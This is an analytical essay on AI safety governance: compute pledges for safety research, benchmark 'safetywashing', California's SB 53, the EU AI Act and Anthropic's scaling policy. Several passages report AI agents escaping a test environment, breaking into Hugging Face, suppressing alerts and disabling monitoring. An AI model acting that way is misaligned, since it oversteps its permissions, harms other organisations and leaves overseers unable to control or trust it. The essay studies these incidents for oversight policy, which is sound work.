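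Much of this fits the evidence. For example, the flaws in SWE-bench Verified went largely unnoticed until strong models had nearly saturated it, and no rule required anyone to look for them. Gasser and colleagues also cite a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that testing before release is far more developed than monitoring afterwards. Without monitoring, nobody can check whether tests before release predicted how models behave in use.

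The claim that decay is inevitable goes too far. According to the essay, models incorporate the lessons of an evaluation "while they are being evaluated", with no human needed in between. That can happen when a benchmark's tasks are part of the training process. In an ordinary evaluation, though, the model's parameters are fixed, and it learns from the test only if the developer later trains on it. An evaluator can slow the decay by keeping tests secret and replacing them regularly, and a measure that decays slowly may be good enough for the few years a regulator needs it.

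They also understate how much their own examples support measurement. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and run more cleanly during it, but researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. The Hubble telescope's mirror had the wrong shape because the contractor trusted a faulty instrument. That measure was bad from the start and had not decayed, since the mirror hadn't adapted to the test. NASA's investigators found that other optical tests had shown signs of the error, and that the contractor had dismissed them as less accurate. In both cases a different kind of measurement revealed the problem, though nobody at Hubble's contractor was willing to act on it. These examples support the case for several measures and better institutions, but not the more general distrust of numbers.

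One of the essay's models for oversight that revises itself is a US Food and Drug Administration policy that lets the maker of an AI-based medical device submit a plan for future changes and for how it will validate them. This model is also weaker than it looks, because the plan covers changes in the product but doesn't make the regulator check whether its own test still works.

Sunset clauses have a drawback that the essay barely discusses. METR could estimate Anthropic's acceleration only because one index covered models from before and after October 2025. If the index had lapsed in between, METR would have had nothing to compare. Statisticians who revise a price index run the old and new versions side by side for a while, and AI evaluators could similarly test the same models on both the old and the new benchmark. Somebody also has to do the revalidation, which can be as laborious as METR's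 check of SWE-bench patches with human maintainers.

METR's review comes close to what the essay recommends, although its main figure comes from the kind of combined score the essay criticises. METR compared that score with computing data, interviews and staff polls, recalculated it in several ways and explained why it might be wrong. The single score did little harm because its users could see how it was made and compare it with other evidence.

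Replacing numbers with procedures would not remove the incentive to do the minimum. If a law required a review with engineers, independent researchers and affected users every six months, a company could hold the meeting, record who came and change nothing. A regulator that wanted to know whether the reviews worked would have to look for decisions they had changed.

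## Shares of computing power promised to safety

A company's promise of computing power for safety research is more convincing than a count of meetings or test hours, because the company gives up chip time it could use to train its next product. But a percentage means little until the company states which total it is a share of, what period it covers, and which work counts as safety. OpenAI's 2023 promise, the best known of this kind, left much of this unspecified.

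### OpenAI's 20 per cent

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out within four years how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. The company said in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike led the team.

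The team lasted less than a year. Both leaders resigned in May 2024, OpenAI disbanded the remaining group of about 25 people, and Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited a half-dozen people who knew the team's work, all of whom said that it never received anything close to 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter and let researchers ask for extra capacity in between, but executives routinely turned down the team's requests.

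Five of these people said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said the shortage had existed from the beginning. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. The sources were anonymous, but their accounts are specific and fit what Leike wrote under his own name.

A 2026 New Yorker investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz put the team's actual share of computing power at 1 to 2 per cent, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. An unsigned summary, *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, adds that the team often got the oldest hardware.

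OpenAI has given a different account of its promise, writing to US senators in the summer of 2024 that the commitment "was always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company". Altman posted the same claim. The 2023 announcement supports this in part, because OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many other teams to contribute. But OpenAI promised the compute for controlling superintelligent systems, and described work on the safety of current products such as ChatGPT as additional. The letter therefore widened both the purpose of the pledge and the range of teams that could use the compute. If work on ChatGPT's safeguards counts, a company with a popular product can reach 20 per cent much more easily.

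### Twenty per cent of what

One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. It could have meant 20 per cent in each of four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years with most of the total in the fourth. These readings differ more than they seem to, because OpenAI's supply of chips was growing quickly.

Suppose a company's chips can do 100 units of work in the first year, and the total triples every year. The table shows what safety researchers would get under three versions of a 20 per cent pledge.

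| Year | Total compute | 20% of each year's total | 20 units every year | 20 units spread over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 20 (20%) | 5 (5%) |
| 2 | 300 | 60 | 20 (6.7%) | 5 (1.7%) |
| 3 | 900 | 180 | 20 (2.2%) | 5 (0.6%) |
| 4 | 2,700 | 540 | 20 (0.7%) | 5 (0.2%) |
| All four | 4,000 | 800 | 80 | 20 |

The most generous reading of the pledge gives safety researchers 40 times as much as the least generous. The words "secured to date" rule out the most generous reading, although many people understood the pledge that way. "Secured" is also ambiguous, since it may include chips ordered but not received. If the company in the example had already signed contracts for another 200 units a year, 20 per cent would be 60 units instead of 20.

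Tripling every year is a plausible rate. Kumar and Manning expected the world's AI compute to grow about fourfold a year, and Epoch AI writes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute has been growing faster than the world's. A pledge tied to a company's total compute on one date will therefore shrink to a very small share of its compute, even if the company keeps the pledge exactly.

The New Yorker's figure has the same problem. If the 1 to 2 per cent is a share of what OpenAI had in July 2023, the team got less than it would have under an even spread over four years. If it is a share of a total that had since tripled, the team got about what an even spread would give, as the second row of the table shows. There is strong evidence that the team got far less than it expected, but weaker evidence that OpenAI broke the literal promise, which runs until July 2027. If the promise let OpenAI leave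 as much of the computing power as possible to the end, nobody could show that the company had fallen behind until the last year, by which time the team that was the main reason for the pledge would have been gone for three years.

A safety team's share of chips can also overstate its share of computing power if its chips are older than the rest of the company's. Suppose a company has 900 of Nvidia's H100 chips and 100 of the older A100s, and gives all the A100s to its safety team. The team has 10 per cent of the chips. But an H100 has a little over three times the processing performance of an A100 by the measure used in US export controls, so the team has only 3.4 per cent of the total performance.

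### The disclosures of 2026

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, covers how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. Safety work used about 6 per cent of the company's compute for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July.

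News reports differed on what this meant. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote that between 6 and 12 per cent of computing resources went to "safety monitoring", and Scripps News repeated this. According to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, the 6 per cent was for safety work in general, and the share rose to 12 per cent for research that AI itself carried out. *אנתרופיק מציגה*, in the Israeli newspaper Globes, gave the same account. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* instead took the 12 per cent as the share of research compute used by AI-led research on any subject.

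The structure of Anthropic's post suggests that the share of compute covers safety work rather than monitoring, because the post treats the oversight of agents and the allocation of compute as separate measurements. The oversight figures count decisions. The Business Times reports that Anthropic screened more than a billion decisions by its agents in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 actions. Anthropic's counting rule also supports this reading. It put compute that advanced safety and capability equally under capability, which is sensible for classifying research projects but would be odd for monitoring. Reuters and Globes also agree on the 12 per cent. They read 6 and 12 per cent as shares of two different totals, one of which is part of the other, rather than as the ends of a range.

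OpenAI's figure comes from an interview that its chief research officer, Mark Chen, gave to MIT Technology Review later that month. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Research Chief Defends Safety Record After Agent Hacks* (2026) reports him as saying that OpenAI had shifted between 5 and 10 per cent of its computing resources from training towards safety. He was defending the company after the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents, and he added that it now monitored all training runs, not only released models. Constantin's *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given a separate figure in August for the compute overhead of its new monitoring.

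| Figure | What it describes | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 6% | Compute used for safety work in one week | AI research and development |
| Anthropic, 12% | Compute used for safety work in the same week, on Reuters' and Globes' reading | Research carried out by AI |
| OpenAI, 5–10% | A change in how the company uses its compute | All computing resources, as reported |
| OpenAI, about 20% | Extra compute for monitoring | Presumably the work under monitoring |

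These figures can't show which company does more. Anthropic's 6 per cent leaves out the chips that serve customers. If research took two thirds of the company's compute, safety work would take 4 per cent of the total. OpenAI's figure is an increase from a starting level that Chen did not give, so a rise of 5 points could have taken the company from 1 per cent to 6 or from 10 to 15. Some of the shifted compute may be used for the new monitoring, so adding the 5 to 10 per cent to the 20 could count some compute twice. OpenAI had paused training of its latest models only days before the interview appeared, so the shift may shrink when training resumes.

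A single week is also a small sample. A company that starts a large training run will report a lower safety share than it would have the week before, even if its safety teams use as many chips as they did then. Anthropic chose which week to report, and although nothing suggests that it picked a flattering one, a company could easily do so. Averaging over a quarter would solve this problem with little extra work.

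#### Who could check

Outsiders can see little of how AI companies divide their computing power. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence on automated AI research as "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". A cloud provider's billing records don't show whether a customer is using the chips to make a model safer. Anthropic plans to let embedded outside evaluators monitor metrics such as its compute shares. METR had access to Anthropic's computing data for its October review, which suggests that such monitoring is practical.

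Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, rate the distribution of compute as one of the easier things for a company to track. They suggest that governments collect the figures confidentially, perhaps publishing only industry totals, and that independent researchers make estimates from public sources. Confidential reports would protect commercial secrets and let officials ask what a company had counted. An industry total would hide which company gives safety the least compute, so it would put little public pressure on any of them.

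Dean and Larsen (2026) propose the most detailed scheme in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, as a way to verify a slowdown in AI development. Each company would log every job its chips run, including the type of work, the user, the model, the data, the type of chip and the hours. It would weight the chips so that an old one counts for less, sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else, and publish the shares. Dean and Larsen argue that this basic version isn't robust enough, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They think further auditing could keep the error at about 6 per cent even with those incentives.

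An error of 6 percentage points would not hide the difference in their example, where capabilities research takes 66 per cent of compute without a slowdown and 20 per cent with one. But 6 points is as large as the whole share that Anthropic reported for safety. An auditor with that margin of error could confirm that a company had roughly halved its capabilities research, but could not tell whether it had a modest safety programme or none.

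### What counts as safety

Suppose a company uses 6 of every 100 units of its research compute for work that only improves safety, and 30 for work that improves safety and capability about equally. Under Anthropic's conservative rule, it would report 6 per cent. If it counted the mixed work as safety, it would report 36 per cent for the same research. Mixed work is common. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to train a model to behave as they want, is a method for aligning AI that also helped turn language models into products people would pay for.

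Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, looked for a statistical way to separate the two. They worked with benchmarks instead of budgets. For dozens of models, they collected scores on ordinary capability tests of subjects such as knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and put the scores on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the tests that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible:

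capability score = w₁ × test₁ + w₂ × test₂ + … + wₖ × testₖ

Because a model that does well on one of these tests usually does well on the others, this single score summarises them fairly well. Ren and colleagues then calculated how closely each safety benchmark correlated with it. When the correlation is high, a developer can raise its safety score just by training a better model. The developer can then present ordinary progress as progress on safety, which the researchers call safetywashing.

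Scores on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with both capability and training compute. Examples include ETHICS, which tests whether a model can predict common moral judgements, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether it repeats popular misconceptions. Others did not, such as MACHIAVELLI, which measures harmful conduct in text-based games. On WMDP, a test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons, more capable models tended to look more dangerous.

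The way a test is scored can make the difference. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70 per cent of the time when it is 70 per cent confident, which is useful for safety because users then know when to doubt it. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better. Take one model that is always 60 per cent confident and right 60 per cent of the time, and another that is always 90 per cent confident and right 90 per cent of the time:

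First model: 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24

Second model: 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09

Both models are perfectly calibrated, but the second has a much better Brier score because it is more capable. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score closely tracked capability, whereas a measure of calibration error alone did not. Calibration error is therefore the better measure for rewarding calibration.

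One objection to the method is that a high correlation doesn't make a property unimportant. If better models give fewer wrong answers about medicines, patients benefit whatever the cause. The reply is that developers will make this improvement anyway, so money set aside for safety should go to problems that better models don't solve by themselves. That is a good way to choose projects, but it would be a poor way to decide whether a model is safe to use.

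Correlation is also weak evidence about cause. If the companies with the largest models also do the most safety training, safety scores will rise with capability even if the safety training caused the entire improvement. A low correlation also proves little on its own, since a benchmark that produced random numbers would have no correlation with capability. The method can show that a supposed safety test mostly measures something else, but people still have to judge whether a test with a low correlation is useful.

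Applying this to compute is even harder, because Ren and colleagues could examine scores after the models existed, whereas a company has to classify a research project before anyone knows what it will produce. An auditor could use their approach afterwards, by asking which test scores last year's safety projects improved and how closely those scores track capability. For current projects, the auditor might ask whether the company would have run them without any safety commitment. Monitoring that a company needs before it can resume its own training would probably not count, however useful it is, because the company would have done that work anyway.

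### Proposals for a minimum share

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton, Yao and colleagues (2024) called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least one third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications were about safety.

A research budget covers salaries as well as compute, so a third of the budget is not the same as a third of the compute. A hypothetical company might spend 80 of every 100 dollars of its research budget on compute and 20 on staff. If safety work gets 6 per cent of the compute and half of the staff, it receives 14.8 per cent of the budget. Even if every employee worked on safety, the share would be only 24.8 per cent. To reach one third, the company would have to move much more compute to safety work.

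How much computing power a company must add to safety research to reach a share of about a third depends on where that power comes from. If 6 of its 100 units of research compute now go to safety and the rest to capabilities, it could transfer 27 units from capabilities research, cutting that work by 29 per cent. Or it could leave capabilities research at 94 units and buy enough new chips to raise safety work from 6 units to 47, nearly eight times as much. It would report about the same share either way, although only the transfer would slow its work on capabilities. It could also report that share by reclassifying 27 units of mixed work as safety research.

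The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes a conditional plan instead of a permanent share. It was responding to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to prepare ways to "pace" automated AI research. Under the plan, experts would first identify which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If a company's work crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move chips and staff to serving customers and building new applications, or to making models safer and society better able to cope with them.

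IFP doesn't specify the thresholds or incentives, and it leaves open what the best allocation is and whether the government should influence it. It wants the government and industry to build verification tools first, including a data centre whose use outsiders could fully verify. This order makes sense, since an incentive based on an unverifiable share would mostly reward careful bookkeeping. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has also discussed reserving resources for safety and limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents, though it has not committed to a figure for either.

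Unlike a minimum for safety, a ceiling on capabilities research, as in Dean and Larsen's example, directly limits the work that worries people. But either one, if set as a percentage, allows more capabilities research as a company's total computing power grows. Suppose a company with 100 units cuts capabilities research from 66 units to 20. If its total triples over the next year, 20 per cent is 60 units, almost as much as before the cut. With a minimum of one third for safety, capabilities research could grow from 67 units to 200 over the same year, though safety researchers would also have three times as much computing power.

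### Whether a quota would help

The first argument for a quota is that an auditor can check it by counting chips, whereas nobody can measure how much a research programme has reduced the risk from systems that don't exist yet. A quota also strengthens safety researchers in disputes inside the company. According to Kahn's sources, after Sutskever left, nobody remaining on the Superalignment team had enough influence to win it compute. A team with a legal claim to a share would not need a powerful ally to get it. If the quota applied to every large developer, a company that obeyed it would also lose less ground to its rivals.

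However, a quota rewards effort whether or not it is useful. Some safety research needs enormous experiments, but some needs mainly a few good researchers and access to a model. A team that has to use up its allocation by the end of the quarter can repeat an experiment at a larger scale. This is wasteful in the same way as the shallow hours in the earlier example of a testing quota, but here the company may also lose research that would have improved its products. The minimum can also become a maximum if managers treat one third as all that safety is owed. Reported shares would probably cluster just above one third, and the easiest way to reach that level would be to relabel mixed work as safety research.

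These objections are strongest against a quota that a company can meet with any project it calls safety research, and weaker against one that covers a narrow purpose and has a published counting rule. However, a narrow rule would exclude useful work that its drafters had not thought of. Requiring companies only to publish the share would reduce their incentive to distort it, but also their incentive to raise it.

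A quota would do most good where a lack of compute limits safety research, but a percentage can't show whether it does. Records of safety teams' requests for compute, and of how many the company refuses, would be better evidence. The refusals at OpenAI revealed more about its priorities than the promised 20 per cent did, but the public learned of them only because people who feared losing their jobs or shares spoke to a reporter.

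## Safety reports required from frontier developers

When OpenAI divided up its chips in 2023, neither California nor the European Union required it to tell anyone how it managed the risks of its most advanced models. Both now require the largest developers to write safety plans, report on their tests and notify officials of serious incidents.

A law can require a company to publish a plan, to follow the plan it publishes, or to reach a result, such as keeping the chance of a disaster below some level. If companies only have to publish a plan, a weak one is enough. If they also have to follow it, a regulator can punish a company for departing from its plan, but not for writing a weak one. Only a duty to reach a result holds the company to a standard it didn't choose.

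### What developers publish and file

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law defines these as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The plan must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The developer decides how much risk is acceptable. It must review the plan every year and publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of any material change.

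Developers also publish a report with each new model. Some of the contents have little to do with safety, such as the company's website, the release date and the languages the model supports. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments and the results. They must also explain how much outside evaluators were involved, and can meet this requirement by reporting that none were.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring a result, because the developer of a model with systemic risk has to assess and reduce that risk, but the Act sets no numerical limit on it. Most leading developers show compliance through the voluntary Code of Practice, whose signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to the news site Arab48. A signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and agrees not to release a model that fails them.

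| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Published | The safety plan, and a report with each model | A summary of the training data; under the Code, summaries of the plan and model reports where these help to manage risk |
| Filed with officials | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months; incident reports, normally within 15 days | The full plan and model reports; incident reports, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
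| Who receives the filings | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The Commission's AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California therefore relies more on the public for oversight, while the EU relies more on its regulator. No California official has to approve a plan, or even read it, before a company releases a model. However, the summaries of internal risks are confidential, and companies can redact trade secrets from what they publish if they describe and justify the redaction.

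The fines also differ greatly. Amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. That is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, the level above which SB 53 treats a developer as large. In the EU, a company with a turnover of €500 million could be fined €15 million, and one with €20 billion could be fined €600 million. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself and restrict access to it (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

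### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 had its first public test within six weeks of taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its safety plan, the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required extra safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI appeared to have released it without them.

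OpenAI replied that it had complied with the law, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). It said the safeguards were necessary only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex didn't have it. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the report released with the model.

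The answer depends partly on a proxy, because OpenAI has said it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and so used "proxy evaluations" and the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work. It also argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. The second argument is stronger, because a plan hardly binds a company that can settle the plan's meaning in the same document that announces the model. SB 53's exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith covers what a company says about its compliance, not the duty to comply.

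The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, and no public ruling has settled the question.

The dispute also shows that the law gives developers a reason to write vague plans. A developer that promises 20 days of testing before each release breaks the law if it tests a model for only 15, while one that promises "appropriate" testing can test for 5 days and argue that it complied. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said that SB 53 sets a low floor because a company can adopt any plan it likes and change it as needed, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

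Someone also has to discover a breach before the law can be enforced. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves enforcement to press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The Midas Project could make its case from published documents alone because OpenAI had announced both the rating and the framework. It would have had much less evidence if OpenAI had rated the model one level lower.

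Supporters see the law as a beginning. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes the annual updates, quarterly summaries and incident reports as a continuous feedback loop. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, describes the law's main purpose as producing evidence for later laws. It recommends that California build up independent evaluation and get fuller information about incidents. Some of the people who worked on the report have since joined institutions it discusses, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services.

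### An attack that nobody had to report

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that this was the most serious incident yet of the kind SB 53's authors had worried about, but that the state said it didn't meet the law's reporting threshold.

The law defines a critical safety incident mostly by the harm that results. Loss of control or theft of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, which has a minimum of $1 billion in damage or 50 casualties. A model that deceives its own developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. During drafting, legislators narrowed some of the categories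 to incidents that result in harm. This spares officials many trivial reports, but it also excludes near misses, which are the least harmful way to learn about a danger. If the Office of Emergency Services received no reports in a year, it couldn't tell whether the models had behaved safely or had nearly hurt someone.

Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the same attack was reportable in Europe, though future incidents may not be. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI itself asked the state to widen its law by requiring developers to monitor models in training and evaluation for attempts to breach other organisations' security.

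California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, used older laws instead. In late September he subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a wider inquiry into security incidents (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued on 16 November, alleging that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, created a public nuisance by doing so, and engaged in unfair or fraudulent practices (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). Press accounts of the suit do not mention a claim under SB 53.

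Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. He is also seeking $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). Penalties for 400 violations would equal one maximum fine under SB 53, but an order to install monitoring and secure the test environments could cost OpenAI far more than either penalty. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and that it has since published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

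Some of OpenAI's publications are now evidence against it. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Disclosure worked here in that an official with power read it and acted. But other companies will have noticed that OpenAI's candour helped the plaintiff, and they may now publish less where the law leaves them a choice.

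### The Commission's first requests

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, within weeks of gaining its enforcement powers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* to 24 August.

Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies and, like other news coverage, links them to the summer's incidents. Mondaq's more precise account describes one set of requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, which went to an unstated number of developers, including some of the most advanced. The requests to more than 30 companies concerned copyright and missing summaries of training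 data, and those companies had also stayed out of informal talks with the AI Office. The figure of more than 30 is therefore a poor measure of how many companies the Commission was questioning about safety.

A request is only a preliminary step. A company risks a fine if it gives misleading information, and the Commission can evaluate the model itself if the answers are insufficient. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman told journalists in September that the Act was no longer "just a set of rules on paper" and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. In mid-October officials were still reviewing the replies and had announced no breach. On 2 December Mätzler still cited the requests as his evidence that enforcement had begun.

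It is too early to say whether the EU's larger fines and stronger powers will make its reports more useful than California's. The AI Office does have a clear advantage over readers of a published plan, because it can ask follow-up questions.

### What disclosure scores measure

Outside groups have tried to score how much companies disclose. The best-known attempt is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere. They check a company's disclosures against 100 yes-or-no indicators about how the company built its main model, what the model can do and how people use it, and give one point for each indicator met.

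The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 40 in December 2025. The three editions are not directly comparable, so these scores alone can't show whether companies became more open and then less so. For the first edition, the researchers searched public sources themselves. For the second, they asked developers to submit reports, and developers disclosed things in them that they had never published, so the index itself caused some of the 21-point rise. This effect of measurement was unusually benign, since disclosure was the goal. The third edition had new and revised indicators and included companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time.

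Adding or removing companies can change an average a lot. If three companies score 60 and two newcomers score 20, the average falls from 60 to 44 although no company has become more secretive. To measure a real decline, the researchers would have to compare the same companies on the indicators that didn't change.

Even if the transparency index were perfectly consistent, it would measure disclosure, not safety. IBM came first in the 2025 edition with 95 points, while xAI and Midjourney came last with 14. IBM's score means that outsiders can learn a great deal about its model, but not that the model is safer than one from a company with 50 points. A developer can earn a point for publishing an alarming test result as well as a reassuring one.

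The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for slower AI development, tries to assess safety more directly. For its AI Safety Index, a panel of experts grades companies on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, planning for existential risks, governance and information sharing. In the summer 2025 edition, Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−. None of the seven companies got better than a D for its plans to control AI systems much more capable than people. In December 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both received a C+.

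The panel's experts can mark down a long document that doesn't support its conclusions, which a count of indicators can't do. But the panel works mostly from published documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire, so a company that does good work in secret will get a low grade, and one that writes well about mediocre work may get a higher grade than it deserves.

Such grades are hard to check against outcomes. In 2026, the two companies with the best grades both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. These companies probably had unusually capable models, ran them in risky tests, looked for misbehaviour and admitted what they found, though the incidents could also mean that the grades are worthless. A company with a worse grade might have had similar incidents without noticing or reporting them. Incidents could be used to test the index only if somebody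 searched every company's records equally hard.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the longest-running test of whether a published promise restrains a company. The first version, from September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which tie a model's dangerous abilities to the safeguards it needs. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release if its safeguards could not handle the danger its models posed. It also promised to define each level before its models reached the one below, so ASL-4 would be defined before any model reached ASL-3.

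In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections because it couldn't rule out that the model would help a novice make a biological weapon. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the current policy didn't define ASL-4. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. It later added that the policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete accepted this but noted that Anthropic had also originally promised "warning sign evaluations", which would show that a model was approaching the next level, and still hadn't provided them.

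Anthropic disclosed the change in a marked-up copy linked from its website, although the main list of revisions didn't mention it. The company also stressed that its board has to approve changes in consultation with a trust set up to hold the company accountable. Still, Anthropic had decided for itself to drop the promise, which was gone by the time the situation it was meant for arrived.

Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, made a more important change. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic calls safety a "collective action problem", in which the total risk depends on several developers, so one that pauses alone may lose its place at the frontier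 without making the world much safer.

This is a serious argument, and it applied equally in 2023. The original promise was valuable because it didn't depend on what rivals did, whereas the new one depends on a condition that may seldom hold because the leading companies are so closely matched. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) notes that version 3.0 also dropped cyberattacks as a category. The previous version had named them as a possible serious risk and left the threshold to be set later. Anthropic still tests for cyberattack abilities, but the policy no longer commits it to any safeguards when it finds them.

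SB 53 was already in force, but it didn't prevent Anthropic from weakening its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic had put the plan that the law requires into a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, and described the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Even if the two had been the same document, the law would only have required Anthropic to publish the weaker version and its reasons for the change. A company can therefore keep its most ambitious promises in a voluntary document, where no regulator can enforce them. But if every public promise became legally binding, companies might stop making ambitious ones.

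Anthropic dropped a pledge that might have required it to delay its next large training run, then later postponed the run anyway. The policy's wording was therefore a poor guide to what the company did. A promise that a company can rewrite doesn't bind it as a contract would, but outsiders can quote the promise when the company changes course, and the embarrassment may slow the change.

### Putting thresholds on one scale

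Readers also have trouble comparing companies' plans. Anterola and colleagues cite a METR review of 12 published policies, which found that 9 contained thresholds for dangerous capabilities, 8 set conditions for halting development, and all 12 had some mechanism for accountability. These counts show which subjects the policies cover, but two policies with thresholds may set them at very different levels.

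Cyberattacks are a good example. OpenAI's "high" threshold depends on what a model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's depends on the additional harm to be expected from the model's help. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold and not Google's, and Anthropic has none. Anterola and colleagues propose translating all such thresholds into expected harm per year:

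expected harm = number of attacks × chance of success × harm per successful attack

An analyst calculates the expected harm from each type of attack with and without AI, and adds up the differences. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attacks of one type a year, 10 per cent succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $100 million. If a model raises the number of attacks to 1,500 and the success rate to 12 per cent, the expected harm is $180 million, so the model adds $80 million. The analyst then multiplies the added harm by a factor that depends on how the company releases the model. If only vetted customers can use it, the factor might be 0.25, which gives $20 million. If anyone can download it and remove its safeguards, the factor might be 2, which gives $160 million.

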